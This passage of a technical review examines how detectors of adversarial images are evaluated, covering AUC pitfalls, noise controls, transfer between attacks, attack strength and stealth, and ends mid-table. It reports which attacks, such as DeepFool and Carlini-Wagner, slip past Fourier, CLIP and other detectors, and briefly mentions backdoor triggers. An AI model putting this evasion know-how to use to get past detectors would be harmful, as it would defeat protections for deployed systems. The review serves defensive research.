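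Even when the classifier labels every original correctly, some attacks fail. Granese and colleagues discard these failures. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, keep them, arguing that this makes the test harder and rewards a detector for catching any attempted interference. In their AutoAttack test on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the detector flagged 100% of the successful adversarial examples and 4.0% of the clean images, but its accuracy was only 84.9%. If half of the test images were altered, it must have flagged about 74% of the altered ones. For every altered image it missed, either the attack had failed or the classifier had been wrong from the start.

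Detecting attempted attacks is a reasonable goal, but it is a different task from detecting adversarial examples, and mixing the two makes an AUC hard to interpret. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of images, the detector's AUC on those is 0.95, and the images on which the attack fails score just like clean images. The AUC over all altered images is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. A less successful attack would produce a lower AUC even if the detector ranked the successful examples equally well.

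Discarding the failures removes this problem but also hides how often the attack worked, so every cell needs a success rate beside its AUC. The weakest Carlini-Wagner attack in Miller and colleagues' tests succeeded on only 31% of its attempts, so most attempts were harmless whether the detector flagged them or not. Without that success rate, the AUC of 0.711 for this attack would simply look like a poor result for the detector.

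### Weak attacks and images near the decision boundary

A weak attack changes an image only slightly, so it succeeds only on images that were already close to the decision boundary. Such images may be blurred, badly cropped or ambiguous, and their anomaly scores may have been unusual before the attack. Once the evaluator discards the failed attacks, the adversarial group contains only these borderline images, while the clean group still contains every kind of image.

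An invented example shows how far this can distort an AUC. Ten clean images have the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.0. A weak attack succeeds only on the three with the highest scores and doesn't change those scores, so the adversarial examples score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. When each is compared with all ten clean images, the adversarial example scores higher in 25.5 of 30 pairs, counting ties as half. The AUC is therefore 0.85, even though the detector didn't respond to the attack.

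The distortion can also lower the AUC. If the attack succeeded only on the three lowest-scoring images and again left their scores unchanged, the AUC would be 0.15. An evaluator might conclude that the attack had made the images look more normal, when their scores were already low before the attack.

An evaluator can fix this by comparing the adversarial examples with their own clean originals. One way is to compute an AUC in which the clean group contains only those originals. Another is to count how many examples score above their own originals. The table gives both measures for the three high-scoring images, and includes a second attack that adds 0.01 to each score.

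| Comparison | Scores unchanged | Scores raised by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC against all ten clean images | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| AUC against the three originals | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Share of examples above their own original (ties count half) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last row is the most sensitive to any effect of the attack, but it is a poor measure of usefulness. If the attack raises every image's detector score by just 0.01, every adversarial example scores above its own original, but an operator has no original to compare with and could not use so small a difference. The ordinary AUC remains the main result, and the other two rows help to explain it. They matter most when the attack's success rate is low or changes between cells, as it does when attack strength varies.

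### Noisy images as a control

Even a perfect AUC against clean originals leaves open whether the detector responds to the attack or to any alteration. Ma and colleagues' protocol addresses this by adding harmless noisy images to the test as well as to the training data:

1. Discard the clean images that the classifier gets wrong, and split the rest into 80% for training the detector and 20% for testing it.
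2. Make an adversarial version of each image.
3. Make a noisy version of each image, with random noise of the same L2 size as the adversarial change.
4. Label the clean and noisy versions negative and the adversarial versions positive, then compute the AUC on equal numbers of all three.

The third step needs adjusting for the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels. For this attack, the noisy version has as many altered pixels as the adversarial image, but they are chosen at random and set to their lowest or highest value. Ma and colleagues justify the control by arguing that classifiers have to cope with random noise, so a detector should not treat a noisy input as an attack.

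A detector that responds equally to any alteration of a given size would have an AUC of 1 against the clean images and 0.5 against the noisy ones. With equal numbers of clean and noisy images, its overall AUC would be 0.75. An evaluator should therefore report the two AUCs separately, because a detector that scores 0.75 against each group would have the same overall AUC.

Miller and colleagues' results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show how much we can learn from the control. They tested Feinman and colleagues' kernel density measure and a detector of their own, which uses the same density estimates but also checks whether the image is typical of another class. They used the FGSM attack, and noise with the same mean and variance as the attack's changes. For the test with both clean and noisy images, they trained the detectors on clean images only. The last column below follows from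 the other two, assuming both tests used the same adversarial examples and the second had equal numbers of clean and noisy images.

| Detector | AUC against clean images | AUC against clean and noisy images | Implied AUC against noisy images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.975 | 0.783 | 0.59 |
| Density in both classes | 0.970 | 0.920 | 0.87 |

The two detectors are nearly tied at separating adversarial images from clean ones, with kernel density slightly ahead. When the clean images are replaced with noisy ones, kernel density is not much better than chance. Most of its apparent success came from detecting that the digit had been changed, while the second detector also distinguished an attack from noise.

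Noise matched in size to an attack can still differ from it in other ways. FGSM shifts almost every pixel value by the same amount, whereas the shifts from Gaussian noise vary, and a detector could learn to recognise that pattern. A detector that passes this control might still raise false alarms on photographs with other harmless changes, such as compression or resizing.

Papers can leave it unclear whether the researchers used such a control. Karkar and colleagues write that noisy training images did not improve their detector's accuracy, and they describe a balanced set of clean and adversarial images. But their diagram of the procedure includes noisy images in both the training and test sets.

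### The attack used for training and the attack used for testing

Testing a supervised detector on the attack it was trained on shows how well it recognises a familiar attack, but a real attacker may use another method. The full comparison is a matrix with one row for each training attack and one column for each test attack. With five attacks, the five cells on the diagonal give results on seen attacks, and the other 20 give results on unseen ones. Sterneck and colleagues reported a complete matrix, but many papers report only the diagonal and one other row.

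The training and test sets must also use different source images. If any version of a photograph, clean or altered, appears in training, no version of it belongs in the test set. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use a fixed split of 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test. Karkar and colleagues split the classifier's test images 90 to 10, which leaves 1,000 originals for each CIFAR test, and average the results over five runs.

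Karkar and colleagues built their detector for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to the previous block's output. The detector records the size of each correction and its angle to a fixed direction. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, turns these measurements into a score. They trained the forest first on each attack in turn and then on FGSM alone, the quickest attack to run.

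| Test attack | CIFAR-10, seen | CIFAR-10, trained on FGSM | CIFAR-100, seen | CIFAR-100, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.949 | 0.827 | 0.999 | 0.715 |
| DeepFool | 0.999 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.726 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.988 | 0.888 | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| HopSkipJump | >0.999 | 0.873 | not tested | 0.749 |

On CIFAR-100, the results for seen attacks are almost perfect, but the detector trained on FGSM ranks more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly. Another detector in the same study, based on natural scene statistics, depended even more on its training attack. It caught 99.9% of the successful Carlini-Wagner examples from CIFAR-10 when trained on that attack, but 8.8% when trained on FGSM.

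Results on seen attacks can also hide that a design change makes a detector worse on unseen ones. Karkar and colleagues trained the classifier so that its blocks move clean images as little as possible. The detector's accuracy rose from 97.1% to 98.7% on FGSM, the attack it was trained on, but fell from 93.2% to 75.2% on unseen Carlini-Wagner examples from CIFAR-10. They think the detector generalised less well because its measurements on the training attack were less varied.

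Three entries in their table of unseen AUCs are almost certainly a copying error. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the table lists 9.48% for AutoAttack and 9.44% for both DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. AUCs this low would mean the detector's scores were badly reversed, and the figures are identical to the false-positive rates that the paper gives for the same three attacks. The full detector also flagged 95% of the successful DeepFool examples at a false-positive rate of 9.44%, which implies an AUC of at least 0.86. The AUC table uses a simplified version of the detector, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

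The performance of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, which learns from an image's similarity to 70 captions, dropped less on unseen attacks. They trained it on PGD and tested it on four other attacks, using three image datasets and three CLIP-style models. The figures below are averages over the nine combinations of dataset and model. MI-FGSM is an iterative gradient attack with momentum, meaning that each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones.

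| Test attack | Mean AUC, trained on the same attack | Mean AUC, trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 |

The unseen attacks differ in how closely they resemble the training attack. AutoAttack includes two variants of PGD, and MI-FGSM is a close relative that used the same budget, step size and number of steps as the training attack. AUC fell most on the flow attack, which bends the image, even though this was the easiest attack to detect when the detector had trained on it. In the two worst cases, AUC on the flow attack fell from over 0.99 to 0.901. An average over unseen attacks would therefore depend heavily on how many relatives of PGD the evaluator included.

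The smaller losses do not show that this detector generalises better than Karkar and colleagues' detector. The two studies used different training attacks and classifiers, and shared only two of their three datasets. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also do not report attack success rates or say whether they removed failed attacks or misclassified clean images.

When a detector is tested on an attack it wasn't trained on, its AUC can fall towards 0.5 or below it. It can fall below 0.5 because the new attack may shift a measurement the detector uses in the opposite direction from the training attack. This happened to one of the detectors that Ma and colleagues trained on FGSM.

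### Detectors with no training attack

Attacks can still influence an unsupervised detector through its settings. Ma and colleagues chose the bandwidth for kernel density and the number of neighbours for LID that gave the highest AUC averaged over all their attacks. The settings of their FGSM-trained detectors were therefore tuned partly on the attacks counted as unseen in the test. Miller and colleagues compared their own detector with OpenMax, an existing method, which they count as supervised because choosing its two settings requires labelled attack examples. They used between 137 and 250 of these.

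The choice of clean reference images matters too. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that needs only a small set of trusted images. It makes many small random changes to the classifier's weights and records how the loss changes on the new image and on each trusted one. For a clean image, the loss should rise and fall together with the losses of trusted images from at least one class, so the score uses the class with the highest average correlation. If the trusted set had no images of some class, clean images of that class might look anomalous, so readers need to know how the evaluator chose the set. The method is mainly meant to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, and the paper describes its evidence on adversarial images as preliminary.

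Results can vary widely between test attacks even when a detector isn't trained on any attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested classifier confidence as a score. With ViT-B/32, one of their three models, confidence had an AUC on CIFAR-10 of 0.659 against the Carlini-Wagner attack and between 0.917 and 0.941 against the other four. With the same model on Tiny ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner was the easiest attack to detect, with an AUC of 0.995. Testing with only one attack or one dataset would have given a misleading picture of this score.

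The score is defined as the largest class probability, but whether high or low values should raise suspicion is left unspecified. Evaluators need to choose that direction before the test and use it for every combination of attack type and strength. If they choose the better direction separately for each combination, they will never report an AUC below 0.5, even when an attack reverses the score.

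### What an evaluation needs to state

| Item | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Clean images | How many there are, whether they include misclassified ones, and the AUC with and without those |
| Attacked images | Whether the classifier labelled every original correctly |
| Failed attacks | Whether the evaluator removed them, with the success rate and the number of adversarial examples in each cell |
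| Originals | The AUC against the examples' own clean originals, above all where the success rate is low |
| Noise control | The type of noise, how its size matches the attack's, and separate AUCs against clean and noisy images |
| Training and tuning | Every attack that influenced the detector's training or settings, and the source of any trusted images |
| Data split | Whether all versions of a photograph stay on the same side of the split |
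| Test attacks | The norm, budget, number of steps and objective of each, and which ones are variants of the training attack |
| Score direction | Which end of the score signals an attack, and whether the evaluator fixed this before the test |

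## How AUC changes with attack strength and stealth

Each AUC describes a detector's performance against one attack at one strength. Plotting AUC against attack strength gives a curve that usually rises, but it can also dip, level off or stay flat, and the detector is not always the reason.

### Plotting the curve

Attack strength covers three settings, and an evaluator should change only one of them at a time.

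The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change the image, and the number of steps determines how thoroughly the attacker searches within that limit. The required confidence, κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, determines how far past the decision boundary the image has to go, and the attack makes whatever change it needs to get there.

An attack that takes more steps does not necessarily change the image more. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran many attacks on six image datasets with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The mean squared change per pixel value was 59 for FGSM, which takes one step, and 35 for BIM, which takes many. FGSM moves almost every value by the full 8, while an iterative attack can move a value up in one step and back down in the next. If an evaluator changes the budget and the number of steps together, the AUC curve mixes the two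 effects.

Step size can also distort the curve. Ten BIM steps of 1/255 can change a pixel value by at most 10/255, so raising the budget from 10/255 to 20/255 does not change the attack, and the curve goes flat. The usual solution is to make the step a fixed fraction of the budget, such as the quarter used by Krakover and colleagues.

The set of attacks also has to stay the same as the budget changes. In the L-infinity results of Granese and colleagues, MagNet's AUC against cross-entropy attacks on CIFAR-10 is 0.982 at a budget of 0.25, 0.525 at 0.3125 and 0.990 at 0.5. The drop comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack, not the budget. Of these three budgets, only 0.3125 includes that attack in the test, and a detection counts only if the detector flags every attack on the image.

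A second line on the same plot should show the attack's success rate, because a stronger attack fools the classifier on more images and so changes which images are in the adversarial group. The evaluator can check how much this matters by redrawing the AUC line using only the images on which the attack succeeds at every strength.

### Why a larger budget usually helps the detector

A detector-unaware attack increases the classifier's error, and its objective doesn't limit the side effects. Once the label has changed, a cross-entropy attack uses the rest of its perturbation budget to make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. The extra change also affects whatever the detector measures, such as pixel noise or the distance to training images.

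By the two-normal formula, AUC should rise with the attack budget and then flatten near its maximum of 1. Suppose clean and adversarial scores both have a standard deviation of 1, and the gap between their means grows in proportion to the budget. If the smallest budget produces a gap of 0.5, the AUC is 0.64. Doubling the budget raises it to 0.76, doubling again to 0.92, and a third doubling to 0.998.

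Krakover and colleagues measured such a gap directly. As they raised the attack budget, the average position of the attacked images in CLIP's image-and-text space moved steadily away from the average for clean images. Granese and colleagues also conclude that detectors recognise large perturbations more easily, but some of their curves don't follow this pattern.

### Kernel density with uncertainty: a dip, a climb and a plateau

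The L1 and L2 results in the appendix to Granese and colleagues' 2022 benchmark suit this kind of plot because each PGD cell contains one attack with one objective. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with L2 budgets for the detector that combines kernel density with dropout uncertainty.

| L2 budget | Cross-entropy: success rate | Cross-entropy: AUC | Gini: success rate | Gini: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
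| 0.125 | 39% | 0.590 | 24% | 0.682 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 0.542 | 45% | 0.705 |
| 0.3125 | 86% | 0.551 | 54% | 0.729 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 0.668 | 64% | 0.754 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.944 | 70% | 0.771 |
| 1.5 | 94% | 0.990 | 70% | 0.771 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.998 | 70% | 0.771 |

On the cross-entropy curve, AUC falls from 0.590 to 0.542 as the budget doubles from 0.125 to 0.25, before climbing at larger budgets. The dip is probably not due to chance, since it also appears with L1 budgets and in the results for the LID detector. A change in the set of fooled images could explain it. The success rate also doubles between these two budgets, so if the images fooled at the lower budget kept their AUC of 0.590, the newly fooled ones would need an AUC of about 0.49 to produce the lower average. The images fooled at the lower budget may be borderline ones that already looked unusual, while the newly fooled ones may be ordinary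 images that the attack has not yet altered enough for the detector to flag.

Another possible explanation is that the larger budget moves images away from the boundary, where dropout uncertainty is high, and into the wrong class, where it is low. A curve for only the images that fool the classifier at every budget would help distinguish the two explanations, because only the second predicts a dip in that curve.

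The defender is worst off at the bottom of the dip, at a budget of 0.25, where the attack fools the classifier on more than three quarters of the images and the detector is barely better than chance. An evaluator who tested only budgets of 1 and above would report AUCs of at least 0.944 and miss this failure.

The AUC may also climb because the attacks get closer in size to the detector's training examples. Granese and colleagues trained this supervised detector on PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.03125, which allows an L2 change of up to 1.73 on a CIFAR-10 image. The detector therefore does best on attacks of about the same size as its training examples, and we cannot tell from the curve alone how much of the rise comes from attack size itself and how much from this similarity.

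The Gini curve levels off for a different reason. Gini impurity is highest when all the class probabilities are equal, so once an image reaches that point, a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Cross-entropy loss, by contrast, has no maximum, so the attacker always gains by making the classifier more confidently wrong. The success rate and the AUC level off at the same budget, which suggests that the attack has stopped using the extra budget. Beyond 1, the horizontal axis no longer measures how much the images change.

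Attacks with the same budget can also differ in strength if they use different objectives. In a toy example with two overlapping clusters of points, Granese and colleagues needed a budget of 1.2 to cut a classifier's accuracy to 50% with the cross-entropy objective, but a budget of 5 with Gini.

The detector has a higher AUC on Gini attacks at budgets of 0.5 and below, and on cross-entropy attacks at budgets of 1 and above. Which attack is harder to detect therefore depends on the budget.

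### Feature squeezing and MagNet: a peak and a flat line

Feature squeezing and MagNet are unsupervised, so the size of a training attack cannot have affected their curves. The next table gives their AUCs against PGD with L1 budgets, again on CIFAR-10.

| L1 budget | Feature squeezing, cross-entropy | Feature squeezing, Gini | MagNet, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.682 | 0.436 |
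| 10 | 0.883 | 0.748 | 0.479 |
| 15 | 0.936 | 0.767 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.963 | 0.763 | 0.508 |
| 25 | 0.976 | 0.747 | 0.514 |
| 30 | 0.983 | 0.726 | 0.519 |
| 40 | 0.990 | 0.714 | 0.533 |

Against cross-entropy attacks, feature squeezing's AUC rises with attack strength, as expected. A strong attack makes the classifier confidently wrong, so if simplifying the image undoes some of the damage, the predictions before and after simplification differ sharply.

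Against Gini attacks, the AUC peaks at a budget of 15 and then falls by about five points. One plausible reason is that the larger alteration survives the simplification, so the classifier is uncertain both before and after, and its two predictions are similar, as they are for a clean image. Images fooled only at larger budgets are a less likely explanation. The success rate rises from 59% to 70% between the peak and the last row, so these newly fooled images would need a below-chance AUC of about 0.43 on their own to account for the whole fall. The AUC falls similarly with L2 budgets, but the same calculation gives 0.55, so newly fooled images could well be responsible there.

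A peak means the strongest attack is not the easiest to detect, even though the attacker has ignored the detector. Testing feature squeezing only at a budget of 15 would give its best result against this attack. An attacker who does take the detector into account can also make the curve fall, by using part of a larger budget to lower the anomaly score.

MagNet's AUC curve is nearly flat. Over the same range of budgets, the attack's success rate against the classifier rises from 45% to 95%, while the detector's scores barely distinguish adversarial images from clean ones.

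However, an evaluator should test larger budgets before concluding that a detector cannot respond to an attack. An L1 budget of 40 allows an average shift of only 0.013 per pixel value, which may be too small to distinguish from MagNet's ordinary reconstruction errors. In L2, MagNet's AUC against cross-entropy attacks reaches 0.672 at a budget of 2, and the L-infinity results above show that it detects very large changes almost perfectly. The flat line therefore means that MagNet is ineffective at the L1 budgets tested, which are large enough to defeat the classifier.

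### AutoAttack at its standard setting

Many papers test at a single strength, most often the one used by RobustBench, a website that ranks classifiers by how well they resist attack. Its main CIFAR-10 ranking uses AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that this setting changes images so much that even a simple detector catches nearly all of them.

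The detector applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into patterns at different scales, from broad gradients to differences between neighbouring pixels. A random forest then learns which mixtures of patterns indicate an attack. The simplest version uses only the image and needs no access to the classifier's internals.

To count the attacks that get past both the classifier and the detector, Lorenz and colleagues define the attack success rate under defence:

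success under defence = attack success rate × share of adversarial examples that the detector misses

For example, an attack that fools the classifier on 90% of images and escapes the detector 10% of the time has a success rate under defence of 9%. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the image-only random forest. Assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the last column follows from their reported F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms.

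| Attack | Success rate | Success under defence | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% | 8% |
| PGD | 99% | 0% | 10% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 43% | 56% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53% | 42% |

The detector does very well on AutoAttack and PGD, but it flags 57% of Carlini-Wagner examples and 56% of clean images, so it can hardly tell the two apart. It does little better on DeepFool. A paper that reports only AutoAttack results at 8/255 therefore overstates how well its detector works.

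Lowering AutoAttack's budget does not fully solve the problem. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test over a range of budgets on ImageNet photographs and pictures of celebrities' faces, and report that other attacks still did better against the detector, even at AutoAttack's best budget. Larger images made AutoAttack, FGSM, BIM and PGD easier to catch, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner remained about as hard to catch. Results on CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images may therefore understate how easy those first four attacks would be to detect in ordinary photographs.

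Success under defence, unlike AUC, includes how often the attack works. Suppose a weak attack fools the classifier on 40% of images and the detector misses 90% of those, a medium attack fools it on 80% and the detector misses 85%, and a strong attack fools it on every image but the detector misses only 5%. The success rates under defence are 36%, 68% and 5%. The attacker does best with the medium attack, which an evaluator might miss by testing only the strongest attack or looking for the lowest AUC.

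The measure doesn't count false alarms, however, so a detector that flags everything reduces it to zero. In one test on a reduced-size ImageNet, a variant of the Fourier detector missed only 0.33% of DeepFool examples, but its F1 score implies that it also flagged nearly every clean image. Lorenz and colleagues replaced that result with an asterisk. Evaluators can avoid this problem by setting the threshold at a stated false-positive rate before counting missed attacks.

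### The same pattern with CLIP in 2026

The detector that Krakover and colleagues published in June 2026 uses neither a Fourier transform nor adversarial training examples, but it has difficulty detecting the same two attacks. The table shows its AUC for attacks on four classifiers.

| Classifier under attack | AutoAttack | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 0.998 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
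| ResNet34 | 0.968 | 0.856 | 0.863 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.984 | 0.786 | 0.773 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.979 | 0.635 | 0.628 |

For every classifier, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were the hardest of the seven attacks to separate from clean images. As a baseline, Krakover and colleagues also ran a wavelet method that estimates how noisy an image is. Its AUC was between 0.88 and 0.98 on AutoAttack and between 0.50 and 0.51 on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. This supports the earlier finding, since it shows that a noise estimate alone is enough to detect AutoAttack at 8/255 most of the time.

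Krakover and colleagues suggest that the shape of the change explains this. They correlated the outlines in each image with the outlines in the attack's change to it, and averaged the results over 200 images. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner changes followed the edges of objects more closely, while the other attacks' changes looked more like random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive.

But the attacks' changes differ in size as well as shape. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that works, while the other five may use changes of up to 8/255. Liu and colleagues measured a mean squared change of about 4 for Carlini-Wagner and 25 for DeepFool, compared with 35 for PGD at the same 8/255. Separating the effects of shape and size on AUC would require testing noise-like and edge-following changes of equal size, or plotting a full curve of AUC against attack strength for each attack.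 Krakover and colleagues used a single budget for each of the five attacks that have one, so their AUCs give one point on each curve.

### Stealth towards people and stealth towards detectors

Researchers usually limit a perturbation to keep people from noticing it, but few papers check whether this works. Liu and colleagues asked computer science students to inspect altered images and collected more than 30,000 judgements on 20 attacks. In the first of three experiments, participants saw the original beside the altered version and said whether the two looked identical.

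Participants noticed a difference in 62.0% of the pairs with noise-based evasion attacks, which include FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and in 92.7% of the pairs with patch-based backdoors. A backdoor attack tampers with the classifier during training so that it responds to a trigger, here a small patch that changes a few pixels by a large amount. Participants also reported a difference in 5.2% of the identical pairs, which is equivalent to a false-positive rate.

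Side-by-side comparison is the hardest test for an attacker, but a person checking uploaded images would rarely have the original. In the second experiment, participants saw three unaltered images from the same dataset as a guide and then judged each image alone. They flagged 49.4% of the noise-based evasion images, 89.0% of the patched ones, and 12.5% of the unaltered ones. Without the guide, they flagged 23.7% of the unaltered images. Human detection rates, like those of automated detectors, should therefore be reported with false-alarm rates.

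The norm of a perturbation only roughly predicts whether people notice it. Across all the attacks, the rank correlation between the L2 norm and the human detection rate was 0.80 in the side-by-side test, 0.57 with the guide images and 0.45 without them. Participants also overlooked noise more easily in complex photographs than in digits on a plain background.

Attacks that people rarely notice can also be hard for detectors to catch, but one doesn't guarantee the other. Participants noticed the Carlini-Wagner change in only 23.3% of side-by-side pairs, and the Fourier and CLIP detectors also struggle with that attack. However, the Fourier detector catches almost all AutoAttack examples at 8/255, a budget at which people miss many noise-based changes even with the original in view. Conversely, people would notice FGSM's changes at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, but in tests by Granese and colleagues,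 feature squeezing had an AUC of only 0.572 against a group of three Gini attacks that included FGSM at this budget.

When a paper calls an attack stealthy, readers need to know who or what it is meant to evade. Penalizing one detector's anomaly score, for example, hides the attack from that detector but may leave it obvious to a person.

### The smallest attack a detector can resolve

Curves are hard to compare across many detectors, so it helps to reduce each one to a single number. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (September 2026), a study of a surgical robot, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues use a detection floor, the smallest magnitude at which the AUC reaches 0.9. They inserted false values into recordings of the robot's joint positions and motor signals, multiplied the size of the insertion by a fixed factor at each step, and interpolated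 between steps to estimate where the AUC reached 0.9.

Their detector scores short windows of data. The floor was equivalent to a 0.14 mm movement of the instrument's tip when the false reading jumped suddenly, and 0.03 mm for random noise. When the same kind of error as the sudden jump built up gradually across a window, the floor was 1.30 mm, which is above the 1 mm that Zhang and colleagues treat as clinically acceptable. They also checked the procedure with insertions of size zero, which gave an AUC of 0.503. Image experiments need a similar check because a difference in how a program saves clean and attacked files could raise the AUC at every strength.

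The same method works on the L2 results of Granese and colleagues. Against cross-entropy attacks, kernel density with uncertainty has an AUC of 0.668 at a budget of 0.5 and 0.944 at a budget of 1, so its AUC reaches 0.9 at a budget of about 0.90. The other floors can be calculated the same way.

| Detector | Floor, cross-entropy PGD (L2) | Floor, Gini PGD (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.30 | none up to 2 |
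| Kernel density with uncertainty | 0.90 | none up to 2 |
| LID | 1.22 | 0.44 |
| Natural scene statistics | 1.31 | none up to 2 |
| MagNet | none up to 2 | none up to 2 |

A lower floor is better, but it has to be compared with the strength an attacker needs. The cross-entropy attack already succeeds on 78% of images at a budget of 0.25, which is below every floor in its column. The floor is also sufficient on its own only if the AUC stays above 0.9 at greater strengths. If the AUC peaks and then falls back below 0.9, the strength at which it does so has to be reported too.

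Zhang and colleagues warn that AUC "is not a deployment figure", because a few high-scoring clean windows can force a high threshold while hardly affecting the AUC. The robot's monitor makes 15,850 decisions per hour of surgery, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 160 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.006%. When Zhang and colleagues required a fixed limit on false alarms instead of an AUC of 0.9, none of the three kinds of insertion had a floor, including the noise that had seemed easiest to detect.

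The image results show a milder version of the same problem. At an L2 budget of 1, kernel density with uncertainty has an AUC of 0.944 on cross-entropy attacks, which is above its floor, but it would have to flag 58% of clean images to catch 95% of those attacks.

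## Why attacks that ignore the detector can push AUC below one half

An attack that ignores the detector can still make images look more normal to it than clean images do. The detector then rates most adversarial examples as less suspicious than clean images, and its AUC falls below one half. In the clearest published case, a detector with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.91 against four attacks had an AUC of 0.0265 against a fifth. But chance, a programming mistake or an unusual set of clean images can also produce a low AUC, so an evaluator should rule these out before attributing the result to the attack.

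### Five checks on a low AUC

1. Compare the gap below one half with the standard error for the number of images in the test.
2. Look for a label or sign mistake. Read some raw scores by hand, and see whether the same program also gives low AUCs for other attacks.
3. Compute the AUC separately for each kind of clean image, and against the adversarial examples' own originals.
4. Find the metric's chance level, which worst-case scoring can lower.
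5. If the gap is still there, the score is probably reversed. Compare the two sets of scores directly, and see how the gap changes with attack strength.

A score with the wrong sign usually affects every result at once. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, had to rule out this error in a study of AI-generated images that involved no attack. Their score uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, to compare an image with a noisy copy of itself, on the assumption that noise changes photographs less than it changes generated images. The AUC was 0.933 on images from one generator, BigGAN, but 0.405 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

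Zhou and Wang give three reasons to treat the low value as real. One formula produced every score, so a wrong sign would have flipped the results for all seven generators. The raw scores were also consistent with the low value, with a mean similarity of 0.957 for Stable Diffusion images and 0.947 for photographs. A second run with fresh noise gave nearly identical scores, with a correlation of 0.989.

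The direction depended on how much noise they added. With a fifth of the noise, the AUC on Stable Diffusion images was 0.534, and with six times the noise it was 0.149. Each value comes from 100 generated images and 800 photographs, so the standard error is about 0.03. An AUC of 0.149 is far below one half, and 0.405 is about three standard errors below it. But 0.534 is too close to one half to support Zhou and Wang's claim that less noise restores the right direction for this generator.

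The third check may explain MagNet's AUC of 0.436 against the weakest L1 cross-entropy attack in the previous section, because that attack fooled the classifier only on the more fragile images.

Variation in quality among clean images can have a much larger effect. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) altered computer-generated faces so that deepfake classifiers would accept them as real, then looked for a score that would reveal the change. One candidate was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average for a class, relative to how much that class's features vary.

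With the ForAda classifier, this score had an AUC of 0.072 when the clean images were real faces saved as compressed JPEGs, and 0.010 with heavier compression. Compression moved the real faces farther from the average than the attack moved the fake ones. An operator can't exclude compressed photographs, so the detector is still unusable even though the cause of the low AUC is known.

### Blind scores and reversed scores

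An AUC close to one half usually means that the score doesn't distinguish adversarial inputs from clean ones, while an AUC well below one half means that the score tends to rank clean inputs as more suspicious than adversarial ones.

*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026), a paper on attacks against a model that generates future video frames before choosing an action, reports two detection scores based on the typical and the largest size of the model's internal values. Both had AUCs of about 0.5 at three attack strengths because the attack's budget kept these sizes normal. A score based on the model's own denoising step still detected the attack, with an AUC of 0.89 at the lowest strength and 1.00 at the other two.

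The same score can have an AUC near one half with one classifier and well below it with another. *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification* (2020) compares two ways of training a classifier that estimates its own uncertainty. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the variance of the predictions had a mean AUC of 0.509 with one classifier and 0.344 with the other, over ten trials with standard deviations below 0.04. An AUC of 0.344 means that about 66% of pairs of one clean and one adversarial image were ranked in the wrong order. The results were similar when misclassified clean images and failed attacks were excluded, so those are unlikely to be the cause.

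However, an AUC near one half does not prove that a detector cannot distinguish adversarial images from clean ones, because a combined value can hide a strong reversal on some of the clean images. With another deepfake classifier, Kim and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.515 against all the clean images, but 0.182 and 0.022 against the two compressed groups. If the full set included those groups, the AUC against the remaining images must have been higher than 0.515.

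### A detector with an AUC of 0.0265

The clearest case of reversal involves a detector based on dropout uncertainty, which measures how much a classifier's outputs vary when random units are switched off. Ma and colleagues trained a logistic regression on this measure alone, using clean, noisy and FGSM images from CIFAR-10 (they call the attack FGM, the fast gradient method). They then tested the detector on five attacks, alongside detectors that use kernel density and LID.

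| Test attack | Dropout uncertainty | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.7053 | 0.6492 | 0.8238 |
| BIM-a | 0.8167 | 0.6915 | 0.8230 |
| BIM-b | 0.0265 | 0.8971 | 0.9161 |
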